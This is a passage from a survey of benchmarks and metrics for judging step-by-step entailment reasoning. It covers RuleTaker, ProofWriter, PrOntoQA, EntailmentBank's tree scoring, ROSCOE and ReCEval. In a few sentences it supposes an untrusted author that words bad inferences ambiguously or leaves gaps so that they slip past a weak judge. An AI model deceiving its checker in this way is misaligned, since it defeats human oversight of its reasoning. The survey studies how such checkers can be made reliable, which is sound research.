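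Using the majority of several labels raises the limit, but ChaosNLI shows that the limit can still be low on disputed pairs. Nie and colleagues gave 200 of the MNLI pairs to a second panel of 100 people. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 86 percent of these pairs, but matched the official five-person label on only 66 percent. One of the models they tested, RoBERTa-large, matched the official label on 67 percent of all the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI and the 100-person majority on 64 percent. This small gap may mean that the model had learned some habits of the original annotators that most people do not share.

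One way to handle annotator disagreement is to discard the disputed items. BaRDa, a benchmark for judging facts and reasoning steps, draws on the Entailer and GPT-3 collections and keeps only the items on which annotators agreed most. This makes the labels more reliable, so when a checker's answer differs from the label, the checker is more likely to be wrong.

But because BaRDa leaves out disputed steps, its score covers only the steps that people find easy to agree on. On ChaosNLI and a companion set, the models' accuracy fell from about 90 percent on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50 percent on those with the least. A benchmark limited to the high-agreement pairs would have made the models seem close to solving the task. A weak judge also needs the most help with disputed steps, since an author trying to get a bad inference past the judge has good reason to word it ambiguously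 or leave a gap that only some readers will notice. A better benchmark would keep the disputed steps, record why people disagreed, and report accuracy on them separately.

Filtering by agreement also doesn't remove errors that every annotator makes. If all the annotators had accepted the step about the Moon, it would have stayed in the benchmark labeled "valid", and a checker that detected the gap would have been marked wrong.

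## Proofs over synthetic rules written in English (2020 to 2023)

People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from others, but researchers can avoid this by having a program write the problems and work out the answers. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) built a large collection of such problems, known as RuleTaker, to test whether a language model could learn to apply rules stated in English without anyone first translating them into logic.

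The program picks names and attributes at random and combines them into a small logical theory of up to 16 facts and 9 rules. A logic engine applies the rules until nothing new follows, and records each conclusion with its proofs. The program turns some of these conclusions into questions with the answer "true", and makes "false" questions by negating conclusions or picking statements the engine could not prove. Templates then turn the facts, rules and questions into English sentences.

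A miniature theory in the same style has two facts and two rules:

- Fiona is young.
- Fiona is quiet.
- If someone is young and not rough then they are kind.
- If someone is kind and quiet then they are nice.

Suppose the question is whether Fiona is nice. The last rule requires her to be kind and quiet. The theory states that she is quiet, but her kindness has to come from the other rule, which requires her to be young and not rough. Nothing in the theory mentions whether Fiona is rough. RuleTaker settles this by *negation as failure*, which means that a statement counts as false if the engine cannot prove it. The proof then takes two steps:

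1. Fiona is young, and nothing proves that she is rough, so she is kind.
2. Fiona is kind and quiet, so she is nice.

The depth of a proof is the number of rules that must be applied one after another, which here is two. A question that repeats a stated fact has depth 0. The entailment tree for this proof has an unusual leaf, "Fiona is not rough", which is not a stated fact. If the fact that Fiona is rough is added, the first step fails and so does the conclusion. The inference is therefore defeasible, although a machine can check it exactly.

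### Answers at depths not seen in training

Clark and colleagues trained the language model RoBERTa to answer "true" or "false" without giving a proof. They trained separate copies on problems of limited depth and tested them all on problems up to depth 5. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Depth of question | Trained up to depth 1 | Trained up to depth 2 | Trained up to depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
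| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 |
| 4 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 |
| 5 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 |

A model trained on questions up to depth 3 answered depth-5 questions almost perfectly. Some of the other scores are far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Clark and colleagues found the likely reason in a model trained only at depth 0, which called every statement false unless the theory stated it. Most of the deeper questions are about provable statements, so "false" is usually the wrong answer.

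Clark and colleagues also deleted sentences from the theories to see whether the model's answers changed correctly. Removing a sentence that every proof needed should always have changed the answer from true to false, but the model made that change 81 percent of the time. On Electricity4, a handwritten set of rules about electrical circuits, the version trained on the deepest problems scored 76.7 percent, while the version trained up to depth 1 scored 97.5 percent. Most of the failures involved a kind of question that the generator had rarely produced. Clark and colleagues left open whether the model was "reasoning" and claimed only that its answers usually matched those of a formal reasoner.

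### Producing the proof as well as the answer

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) added a proof to the answer. The program uses RoBERTa to predict the answer, which facts and rules belong in the proof, and which arrows connect them. An optimization step then selects the most probable set of arrows that forms a connected graph and meets structural constraints, such as having no arrows between two facts. In Fiona's case, the rule about kindness would have arrows coming from "Fiona is young" and from a marker for negation as failure. The rule about niceness would have arrows coming from the kindness rule and from "Fiona is quiet". The graph leaves out the intermediate conclusion that Fiona is kind, so a reader has to work it out.

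Saha and colleagues counted a proof as correct only if it exactly matched one of the engine's proofs. PRover produced a correct proof for 87.1 percent of questions overall. At depth 5, 99.3 percent of its answers were correct but only 65.1 percent of its proofs were, so about a third of the time it gave a correct answer with an incorrect proof. The errors were often small, and on average PRover found six of the seven arrows in a depth-5 proof. But PRover does not derive its answer from the proof, so even a perfect proof might not explain why it gave that answer.

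*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) tested two ways of producing a proof with T5, a language model that generates text. The all-at-once version takes the theory and the question and generates the answer and the complete proof in a single output. On the same test as PRover, it got 96.2 percent of proofs right overall and 86.4 percent at depth 5.

The iterative version first takes the theory without the question and generates one new conclusion that follows from a single rule, together with the proof of that step. The program adds the conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, repeating this until the model generates no new conclusion. For Fiona, the first run should produce "Fiona is kind", the second "Fiona is nice", and the third nothing. After the last run, the program looks for the question among the conclusions and joins the relevant steps into a proof.

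Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions on problems up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5. With negation as failure, the percentages of correct proofs were:

| Depth of proof | All at once | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 98.2 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 93.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 27.4 | 87.8 |

The iterative version was slightly worse at the depths used in training but far better beyond them. It never has to do more than one inference per run. Once "Fiona is kind" is in the theory, "Fiona is nice" is only one rule away, and the same would hold at the end of a much longer proof. The all-at-once version has to plan and write a longer proof than any it has practised on. Errors can still build up over repeated runs, but Tafjord and colleagues found single steps reliable enough to keep the total small. (The comparison may slightly favour the iterative version,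 since some theories in the depth-3 dataset have conclusions up to seven steps deep, even though no question asks about them.)

The iterative version also did better on the handwritten rules, with 97.1 percent of proofs correct on Electricity4 against 82.0 percent for the all-at-once version. Its main drawback is that it derives everything it can, relevant to the question or not, so the growing theory may no longer fit in the model's input.

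Its proofs are faithful at the level of whole steps, because the program finds the answer by taking those steps. How the model gets from the premises to the conclusion within a step remains hidden. A proof generated all at once is not guaranteed to be faithful even at the level of steps, but Tafjord and colleagues checked such proofs by asking the model about each step as a separate question. At depth 5, the model trained up to depth 3 confirmed every step in only about half of its correct proofs.

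### Shortcuts in randomly sampled problems

Good scores on unseen depths do not prove that a model has learned to reason, because the test problems come from the same generator as the training problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, tested this with BERT and a simpler set of logic problems without negation. They first set the model's weights by hand so that each layer performed one step of forward chaining. This version solved every problem up to depth 10, which proved that BERT was capable of the task.

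Zhang and colleagues then trained standard BERT models on problems from two generators. The rules-first generator produced random facts and rules and computed what followed from them, much as RuleTaker does. The truth-first generator assigned truth values to statements, then generated facts and rules to match. Each generator could produce any problem in the set, so a model that had learned the logic should have done well on problems from both. A model trained on rules-first problems scored 95.5 percent on new ones at depth 6, but only 57.3 percent on truth-first problems of the same depth. A model trained on truth-first problems scored 99.9 percent on truth-first problems at depth 2 and 53.0 percent on rules-first ones. Training on both kinds together seemed to solve the problem, but accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2 percent when the researchers slightly changed the truth-first generator.

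One cause was the number of rules. The more rules a theory has, the more statements it can prove, so a model can do well by answering "true" when there are many rules. In the rules-first data, "true" was the correct answer for about half of the problems with 38 rules but for 92.7 percent of those with 80. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this pattern from the training data, accuracy on truth-first problems at depth 6 rose from 57.3 to 68.1 percent. This shortcut comes from logic and would appear in almost any random sample, whereas shortcuts in ordinary entailment datasets often come from annotators' habits. Other features, such as the number of facts, also correlate with the answer, and removing several of these correlations at once takes an impractical amount of data.

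The experiment is strong evidence against trusting a bare "true" or "false" from a model like BERT, but it did not test models that write out their steps. Counting rules would not help the iterative ProofWriter much, because it has to write a particular conclusion, which the count doesn't indicate. It might use some other shortcut within a step, but a logic engine can still check what it wrote and reject an invalid step.

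Random sampling also makes it hard to compare scores across depths. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) reports that in the version of ProofWriter that allows the answer "unknown", a model that always gave that answer would score 66 percent at depth 0 but only 4 percent at depth 5. Random theories also do not represent the hardest problems that such rules can express. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) describes a way to build hard RuleTaker theories from 3SAT, a standard family of difficult logic problems.

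### Checking every step a model writes

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) used a program to check chains of thought exactly. Their dataset, PrOntoQA, contains problems about simple hierarchies. In one example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals and no carnivore is herbivorous, and the model has to decide whether the statement "Fae is not herbivorous" is true, given that Fae is a cat. The sentences follow such a simple grammar that the program can translate each line of the model's reasoning back into logic and test whether it follows from the lines before it.

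The program also records whether a step is useful. From "Fae is a carnivore", a model may validly conclude that Fae is a mammal, but that does not help answer the question. Saparov and He call such a step *misleading*. They also distinguish a step that applies one rule from one that skips intermediate steps, such as going straight from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal".

They tested several versions of GPT-3 in September 2022, giving each eight worked examples before the question. Only the strongest version did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented words such as "wumpus" in place of real animals, about 93 percent of that version's steps were valid under the strictest standard and about 6 percent were invalid. When a proof failed, the first departure from the correct path was usually a valid but misleading step. The model could make single inferences but often chose the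 wrong one and did not return to the correct path. Its accuracy fell to chance on five-step problems that listed the rules in the reverse of the order needed.

Someone checking a finished argument can handle misleading steps fairly easily, because these steps are valid and accepting them does no harm. If they lead nowhere, the checker will see that the proof never reaches the hypothesis. Invalid steps are more dangerous, but in PrOntoQA a program can find them without human judgment.

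The model did better when the hierarchy matched the real world, and in that case its accuracy did not fall as proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge, which let the model skip steps. A convincing argument about real animals is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than one about invented categories such as wumpuses.

### Newer models and longer problems

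Researchers still used these datasets in 2025. *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025), for example, tests models on the five-step problems from ProofWriter and PrOntoQA. Newer benchmarks include much deeper problems. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) uses true-or-false problems that are based on the logic programming language Prolog and reach at least depth 22. Most of the models it covers become much less accurate after depth 10, and several approach the 50 percent accuracy expected from guessing. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate through depth 16 and declined at depths 20 to 22. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 through depth 12 but was near chance by depth 22.

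Models also do worse on longer puzzles in English. On *CogniLoad* (2025), a benchmark of generated puzzles, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved 97 percent of puzzles at a length setting of 20 and 27 percent at 250. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) includes a task where models fill in missing parts of short formal proofs. Most of the ten best models did worse as the proofs grew longer, but the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 hardly changed.

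These benchmarks measure depth and length differently, so their results are not directly comparable with RuleTaker's. Still, models have solved problems well beyond the five steps at which GPT-3 failed, and the better ones now fail mainly on problems much longer than a typical entailment tree.

### Vagueness and unstated knowledge

In a synthetic problem, a program can determine exactly whether a step is valid, and can do so for millions of steps without human labour. The result depends on the logic engine's conventions, which may not match how people read. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory whose only sentence is "If my car does not have gas then it is not working." Their model outputs that the car is not working because the theory does not prove that the car has gas, whereas most readers would draw no conclusion. The version of ProofWriter that allows "unknown" treats a missing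 fact as unknown, which is closer to ordinary reading.

Vague sentences are harder to handle, and RuleTaker has no borderline cases of "young" or rules like "most birds fly", whose exact logical meaning is less clear. Clark and colleagues paid people to reword the facts and rules in more natural English. RoBERTa scored at most 66.6 percent on the reworded problems without special training, and 98.8 percent after training on similar ones. But the logic engine still worked out the correct answers from the original facts. When one person reworded "Charlie is green" as a remark about green teeth, the engine still treated the original fact as true, although the new sentence does not strictly support it.

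The theories also include every rule that a proof needs, whereas ordinary writers leave out what they expect readers to know. Clark and colleagues would like a model to conclude "my house has a roof" from "buildings have roofs", even if it isn't told that houses are buildings. They also want conclusions to be justified by the information provided, which they acknowledge conflicts with the first aim. A logic engine could not derive the conclusion about the roof without the missing premise.

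## EntailmentBank and the scoring of trees against a reference (2021)

A logic engine can't produce proofs that depend on everyday knowledge, so Dalvi and colleagues trained and paid three students to write them for EntailmentBank. The students wrote trees for 1,840 randomly chosen questions from ARC, a collection of 7,787 multiple-choice questions from grade-school science. The trees have 5,881 steps in all, or 3.2 per tree, although the paper's introduction gives the average as 2.7.

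For each question, a program suggested facts from WorldTree, an existing collection of sentences about science and general knowledge. A student annotator picked the useful ones, combined a few into a first conclusion, and worked upwards until the tree reached the hypothesis. If WorldTree lacked a fact they needed, the student could write it. Another annotator then reviewed each step. A tree took about 20 minutes on average, and the whole dataset about 600 paid hours.

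Under the guidelines, a single step might combine two facts or apply one rule, and complex conclusions had to build on simpler ones. Half of the trees have one or two steps, and the rest have 3 to 17.

Dalvi and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 steps and found six common types of inference:

- Substitution replaces one thing in a sentence with another, such as a category with one of its members.
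- Inference from a rule applies a stated rule to a case.
- Further specification or conjunction combines the details of two sentences.
- Inferring a class from properties works out what kind of thing something is.
- Property inheritance passes a property from one thing to another.
- Sequential inference works out the order of events.

A typical substitution, shortened here, combines "a reflective object reflects light" and "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" to conclude that a mirror reflects light. This step is deductively valid, but the paper's example of property inheritance is weaker. Its premises are "an animal's shell is usually hard" and "something hard can be used for protection", and its conclusion is "an animal's shell is usually hard for protection". The premises establish that a shell could protect an animal, while the conclusion seems to be about why shells are hard. A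 program that reproduced this step would still get full marks, because the scoring compares its output with what the annotator wrote.

### An earlier Polish corpus

Dalvi and colleagues call EntailmentBank the first dataset of multistep entailment trees. They also make the broader claim, wrongly, that no dataset of multistep entailments existed. Six years earlier, Przepiórkowski, Kozakoszczak and colleagues, in *Towards a Taxonomy of Textual Entailments*, described a Polish corpus in which annotators had broken more than 120 entailments into almost 800 small steps. The Institute of Computer Science of the Polish Academy of Sciences has put the corpus online.

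Each Polish derivation instead rewrites a text little by little until it becomes the hypothesis. One starts from a long sentence about a writer named Lamb, who wrote a biography of Genghis Khan and later "numerous biographies and history books". The annotators dropped the dates, then the clause about Genghis Khan, then the history books, and finally used synonyms to reach "Lamb authored many biographies". The text already contained everything in the conclusion, apart from knowledge of what the words mean. An entailment tree combines sentences that may come from different places, so it can reach conclusions that none of them contains.

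Sammons (2010), another precursor, announced annotations of the inference steps needed to prove entailments from the contests, in *new annotations for Recognizing Textual Entailment corpus*. He wanted to give programs partial credit, since solving one step of several rarely changed the final answer. The proofs in ProofWriter are also trees of English sentences, but a program generated them from artificial rules. EntailmentBank's claim to be first therefore holds for human-written trees that combine separate premises.

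In the Polish corpus, annotators had to derive every hypothesis that the contest had marked as entailed, including those they found unconvincing. They classified each rule they used as strong, defeasible or, for the worst, a "wishful thinking fallacy". EntailmentBank lacks this useful classification, so the mirror step and the shell step count equally.

### Three tasks and a baseline

EntailmentBank sets aside 340 questions for testing. In each of its three tasks, a program receives the question, the answer and the hypothesis, and has to produce the tree. The tasks differ in the other sentences available:

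- Task 1 supplies exactly the leaf premises of the reference tree, the one the annotator wrote.
- Task 2 mixes those leaves with 15 to 20 distractors, which are sentences that the reference tree does not use.
- Task 3 supplies the whole corpus, and the program has to find the leaves itself.

The hypothesis always contains the correct answer, so a program never has to recognize that a claim cannot be proved. A weak judge most needs to know whether the program would also build convincing trees for false claims, and a high score would not show this.

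Dalvi and colleagues trained a baseline called EntailmentWriter, built on the 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Like the all-at-once ProofWriter, it generates the complete tree in one output. Each input sentence has a label, and the model writes the tree as a line of text. For the eruption example the line is:

`sent2 & sent5 -> int1: Eruptions block sunlight; sent4 & int1 -> hypot`

Here "&" means "and", and the arrow means "entails". The labels sent2 and sent5 stand for the two sentences about ash, sent4 for the sentence about plants, and hypot for the hypothesis. The model has to write only one sentence, the intermediate conclusion labeled int1. It refers to leaves only by label, so it cannot misquote them.

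The corpus in Task 3 is too large for T5's input, so a separate program first retrieves 25 sentences that seem relevant. On average, these include only 66 percent of the leaves in the reference tree. Hong and colleagues, who used the same retrieved sentences, report that at least one leaf was missing for 68 percent of questions. EntailmentWriter could therefore have matched the full reference tree on at most about a third of the questions in Task 3.

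### How the score works

Two trees can express the same conclusion in different words, so the scoring program first has to decide which conclusions correspond. It does this by looking at the leaves beneath them. If A is the set of leaves beneath a conclusion in the generated tree and B is the set beneath a conclusion in the reference, their Jaccard similarity is

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of leaves they share divided by the number that appear in either. The program pairs each generated conclusion with the reference conclusion that has the highest similarity. A generated conclusion that shares no leaves with any reference conclusion is paired with a blank.

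The program then computes separate F1 scores for the leaves, the steps and the intermediate conclusions. Precision is the share of items in the generated tree that are correct, recall is the share of items in the reference that the generated tree includes, and F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a generated eruption tree uses the leaves "ash blocks sunlight", "plants will die without sunlight" and the distractor "eruptions emit lava". Two of its three leaves are correct, and it includes two of the reference's three leaves, so its leaf F1 is 67 percent.

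A step counts as correct only if its set of premises exactly matches that of the corresponding reference step. The program checks the wording of intermediate conclusions with BLEURT, a model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning. A generated sentence passes if its rating against the paired reference sentence is above 0.28. Dalvi and colleagues chose this threshold using 300 pairs they had labelled by hand. They report a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.80, meaning that the method passed 88 percent of the good matches and 20 percent of the bad ones.

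Finally, each part gets an all-correct score, which is 1 if its F1 is 100 percent and 0 otherwise. A tree is perfect overall only if its leaves, steps and intermediate conclusions are all correct. EntailmentWriter's results on the test questions, in percent, were:

| Task | Leaf F1 | Step F1 | Intermediate F1 | Perfect trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: reference leaves only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
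| 2: leaves plus distractors | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 3: full corpus | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The conference version gave 35.6 percent for perfect trees in Task 1, and later papers often repeat that number. A larger correction lowered the all-correct score for intermediate conclusions in Task 1 from 52.9 to 38.5 percent. The likely cause is a bug that Hong and colleagues found in the scoring code. The code gave full marks if every conclusion in the generated tree was right, even if some reference conclusions were missing.

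Many reference trees are tiny, which inflates the share of perfect trees. In the test set, 87 of the 340 have a single step. In Task 1, a program could match all of these and score 25.6 percent by joining all the sentences it receives into one step, ignoring their content. EntailmentWriter scored about 10 points higher. In Task 2 it matched 79 percent of the one-step trees and 18 percent of the two-step trees, but none of the 79 trees with five or more steps. About four-fifths of its perfect trees in Task 2 had one step. In those cases the model chose the right premises but did not have to write any conclusion of its own.

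### Valid trees that score zero

Comparing a tree with a reference makes sense only if there is essentially one right tree. Dalvi and colleagues thought this was a reasonable approximation for Tasks 1 and 2, where the supplied sentences leave little room for a different argument. For Task 3, they removed sentences similar to the reference leaves from the corpus. This doesn't help a program that finds a different argument. If it proves that eruptions can kill plants by way of lava, for example, its leaf F1 may be zero even though the tree is sound.

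The approximation also fails when the leaves are identical. Suppose the annotator had placed all three leaves of the eruption tree directly beneath the hypothesis, in one step, and a program produced the usual two-step tree:

| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Reference, only step | ash clouds; ash blocks sunlight; plants die without sunlight | hypothesis |
| Generated, step 1 | ash clouds; ash blocks sunlight | eruptions block sunlight |
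| Generated, step 2 | eruptions block sunlight; plants die without sunlight | hypothesis |

The leaves are the same, so the leaf F1 is 100 percent. "Eruptions block sunlight" has two of the three leaves beneath it, which gives it a Jaccard similarity of 2/3 with the hypothesis, the only conclusion in the reference. The scoring program pairs them. No generated step has the reference's three premises, so the step F1 is 0 and the tree fails. The result is the same if the reference has two steps and the generated tree merges them. Dalvi and colleagues describe the splitting case, and in their example the split tree arguably follows their guidelines better than the reference does, since they had asked for one inference per step.

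Scoring trees against a reference affects some programs more than others. Hong and colleagues' program, METGEN, builds trees only from steps with two premises. In 26 percent of the test questions, the reference tree has a step with more than two premises, so METGEN's tree cannot be scored as perfect, even if every step is valid.

Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 of EntailmentWriter's Task 1 trees by hand to check how much the automatic score underestimates the model. They accepted 58 percent of the trees, while the automatic score was about 36 percent. With only 50 trees, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 71 percent, but even the low end is above the automatic score.

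Hong and colleagues found a smaller gap when three students rated trees for 100 test questions. On Task 1, a smaller version of EntailmentWriter scored 35 percent automatically and 46 percent by hand, while METGEN scored 36 and 53 percent. METGEN led by only 1 point on the automatic score but by 7 points on the students' ratings, although a sample of 100 is too small to measure its advantage precisely.

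### Invalid steps that earn credit

Most of the trees that the score rejects do contain errors. Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 trees that the score had marked as imperfect and found that about half had missing or incorrect leaves. One tree, meant to explain why mosquitoes fly towards carbon dioxide, left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood. About a quarter of the trees were valid despite being rejected. In another fifth, the model had chosen the right leaves but combined them badly. When asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, it combined a sentence about a person in the room with one about a person looking in, and wrongly concluded that the person outside could see the person inside.

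The scores for parts of a tree can also be too high. Hong and colleagues show a generated tree that combines a relevant fact with a distractor to reach a conclusion that does not follow. Its step F1 is 0, but its intermediate F1 is 100 percent. The scoring program paired the bad conclusion with the reference hypothesis, and their wording was similar enough to count as a match. It also paired the generated hypothesis with the reference hypothesis, and these two are always identical because the hypothesis is given as input. The code does not penalize matching two conclusions to the same reference sentence. This helps explain how EntailmentWriter got an intermediate F1 of 35.9 percent in Task 3 with a step F1 of only 7.4 percent.

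The overall score catches this case because the steps have to match too. An invalid tree can still pass if the premises are right and the model's conclusion is wrong but similar to the reference, as the 20 percent of bad matches that passed BLEURT suggest. When the annotator's own step is weak, as with the animal shell, an exact copy still gets a perfect score.

### Scoring without a reference

Trees can be scored against a reference only if someone has already spent 20 minutes writing one for the question. Dalvi and colleagues trained a version of EntailmentWriter that generates its own leaves and tested it on an independent set of questions from several domains. These questions had no reference trees, so the researchers read a sample of the output themselves. They judged about 35 percent of the trees valid and informative. Around a quarter of the rest were valid but mostly repeated the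 question and answer.

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) proposed 18 automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning, many of which need no reference. Some convert each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measure how close each step is to the nearest sentence in the problem. One of these, called "faithfulness", measures resemblance to the problem statement, not what led the model to its answer. Others use an NLI model to look for contradictions between two steps or between a step and the problem. A third group rates grammar and how predictable the text is to a language model.

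None of these scores measures whether the premises are enough to support the conclusion. In the step about the Moon reflecting sunlight, the conclusion contradicts neither premise, so ROSCOE's logic scores should not fall. The conclusion is also fluent and on topic. ROSCOE's typical error is therefore to accept a fluent argument that lacks a necessary premise. It can also reject sound arguments when someone uses a cutoff chosen on another dataset. Golovneva and colleagues found that a cutoff for detecting repetition that worked on EntailmentBank, about 0.95, would flag almost every chain in another science dataset, including the undamaged ones.

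*ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing validity. It splits each step into premises and a conclusion, and uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A neutral conclusion gets a low score, so a good NLI model should give the step about the Moon a low score. However, if an author leaves out the fact that plants are producers, a biologist would accept the step, but the NLI model may label it neutral, and ReCEval would then penalize it.

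Prasad and colleagues added a more relaxed test for this reason. It measures how much the premises help a language model to produce the conclusion:

log p(conclusion | premises) − log p(conclusion),

where p is the probability that a trained model gives to the sentence, with or without the premises in its input. The difference is large when the premises make an otherwise unlikely sentence likely. This tolerates unstated premises, but it probably also lets the Moon back in, since any two sentences about the Moon at night make a familiar fact about moonlight easier to guess.

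An entailment test alone also can't catch a step that repeats a premise as its conclusion, because every sentence entails itself. Such repetitions made up 41 percent of the faulty steps that Dalvi and colleagues found in EntailmentWriter's trees. ReCEval therefore has a separate score for how much each step helps a model predict the answer, given the steps before it. The score uses the answer the reasoning reaches, whether or not it is correct, so a step that leads to a wrong answer can still count as informative.

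ReCEval scores a whole chain by its worst step, as ROSCOE does for many of its measures. This suits proofs, since one invalid step can make a proof fail. But a valid tree can also get a low score because a single valid step was wrongly scored low, and this is more likely in longer trees.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Both papers tested their scores by damaging human-written chains from EntailmentBank and checking whether the damaged ones scored lower. They report Somers' D, which is 1 if every damaged chain ranks below every intact one and 0 if the ranking is no better than chance. The score ranks a random pair of chains, one damaged and one intact, correctly with probability (1 + D)/2, counting ties as half.

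For errors planted in the intermediate conclusions, ReCEval scored 0.89 on hallucinated content and 0.88 on added negations, both equivalent to ranking about 94 percent of pairs correctly. On a third type of error, which the paper calls "swap", it scored only 0.39, or about 70 percent. The best ROSCOE scores on the same chains were 0.62, 0.82 and 0.22, respectively. ROSCOE was better at detecting verbatim repetition, with 0.83 against ReCEval's 0.66.

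The results are much worse for errors that models make on their own. ReCEval's correlation with human ratings of overall quality was 0.36 for chains of thought on school math problems and 0.22 for those on questions about short passages. ROSCOE's was lower on both. Golovneva and colleagues report higher correlations for ROSCOE, from 0.54 to 0.82 across five datasets, but each is the best result over many scores and types of error. They describe most of the correlations with human judgment as moderate.

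Planted errors are easier to find than a model's own mistakes, because a program makes them by a simple rule, such as inserting "not" or an unrelated sentence, while a model's mistakes tend to look like the rest of its writing. One chain that Prasad and colleagues took from a model starts from the facts that the Moon is a moon and the Earth is a planet, and concludes that both are planets. It then goes from "gravity causes orbits" to "gravity causes moon to orbit earth" without ever stating that the Moon orbits the Earth. The final answer, Earth's gravity, is correct. Performance on planted errors is therefore weak evidence of whether a metric would catch a capable author's bad steps when they look much like the good ones.

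### Asking a model about each step

The other common approach is to show a language model the premises and conclusion of one step and ask whether the conclusion follows. This judges each step by its own premises, so a proof isn't penalized for splitting or merging steps, or for taking a different route from the reference, such as the one through lava. The judge's accuracy depends on the model and its instructions.

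Hong and colleagues' raters found that 38 percent of the steps sampled from EntailmentWriter's Task 2 trees were valid. Another 17 percent would have been valid with one more premise from the sentences supplied. A judge model may fill in the missing premise from background knowledge, as human readers do without noticing, and would then pass 55 percent of the steps instead of 38. A judge instructed to be strict would reject that 17 percent, along with some steps that ordinary readers find complete. The strict judge is safer for checking an untrusted author, because the author can repair a rejected step by stating the missing premise, while a gap that the judge fills silently will not be fixed.

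## Searching for trees: forward, backward and verifier-guided methods (2022 to 2024)

EntailmentWriter receives the hypothesis before it writes any steps, and it sometimes writes a step that fits the hypothesis but doesn't follow from the premises. One test hypothesis is that the next new moon will occur on June 30. Given the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase occurs 28 days after it last occurred, the program concluded that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2, although neither premise mentions June. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, trace this error to the hypothesis and describe the trade-off behind it.

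A generator that receives the hypothesis tends to write relevant steps that may not follow from their premises. Without the hypothesis, it has only the premises to work from, so its steps are more often valid, but many are irrelevant. From "eruptions produce ash clouds" and "eruptions emit lava", it might conclude that eruptions produce both ash and lava, which is true but doesn't help show that plants die. Irrelevant steps were manageable for the iterative ProofWriter because its small artificial theories have few consequences. Ordinary sentences combine in far more ways, so a program has to choose which combinations to try.

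### Forward search over pairs of sentences

*Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022) describes SCSearch, a program that does not show the hypothesis to the model that writes the steps. That model, a version of T5, takes two sentences and writes a conclusion. A second model scores how promising each pair of sentences is for reaching the hypothesis, and a third decides whether a new conclusion entails the hypothesis.

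The program starts with every pair of premises and runs the step model on the highest-scoring pair. It then pairs the new conclusion with each sentence it already has and chooses again. It stops when a conclusion entails the hypothesis, or after 20 steps.

With 25 premises there are 300 possible first pairs, so 20 steps cover only a small part of the search. When Bostrom and colleagues tried the pairs in the order they were listed, the program reached the hypothesis for 33.5 percent of questions without distractors but only 5.3 percent with them. A trained scoring model raised the rate with distractors to 47.4 percent if it was given the hypothesis, but only to 7.9 percent if it was not. Training the step model further, on about 120,000 partly synthetic inferences from Wikipedia, raised the full system's rate to 52.9 percent.

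Three annotators then judged 100 steps from each program without knowing which program wrote them. They accepted 82.3 percent of SCSearch's steps, against 65.0 percent for a model of the same size that wrote whole trees, like EntailmentWriter. The remaining errors often came from combining unrelated sentences. For example, the step model combined "earthquakes can change the Earth's surface" with a definition of "rapidly" and concluded that earthquakes change the surface rapidly.

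Bostrom and colleagues also tested whether a program can avoid proving false claims, which EntailmentBank's own scores don't measure. They paired half of the premise sets with a hypothesis from a different question. With distractors present, SCSearch gave a true hypothesis a higher score than a false one about 85 percent of the time. The whole-tree model's confidence in its own trees was higher for the true hypothesis only 62 percent of the time, so it wrote trees for false claims almost as confidently as for true ones. Another version, which predicted whether the hypothesis was true before writing a tree, reached 95 percent, but its trees played no part in that prediction.

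This test may be easier than it looks. Yang and colleagues used a version in which the false hypotheses came from random questions, and a plain classifier solved it almost perfectly because those hypotheses shared few words with the premises. Bostrom and colleagues chose false hypotheses that shared more words with the premises for the version behind the figures above, which should reduce the problem.

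SCSearch also has a weak point at the top of the tree, where the third model alone decides whether the last generated sentence entails the hypothesis. That model accepted that "a new moon will occur on June 30" entails "the *next* new moon will occur on June 30", which doesn't follow if there is an earlier new moon. It also rejected the inference from "sugar is soluble in water" to sugar cubes dissolving in water. Bostrom and colleagues set a strict threshold for accepting an inference. On their labelled examples, about 96 percent of the inferences the model accepted were correct, but it rejected about a third of the correct ones.

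### Working from both ends

In a forward search, it is unclear in advance which conclusions will be useful. METGEN, Hong and colleagues' program, can also work backward from the hypothesis. A backward step takes the hypothesis and one premise and writes the missing premise, such as "eruptions block sunlight" in the eruption tree. The missing premise then becomes the new target, which forward steps can try to reach.

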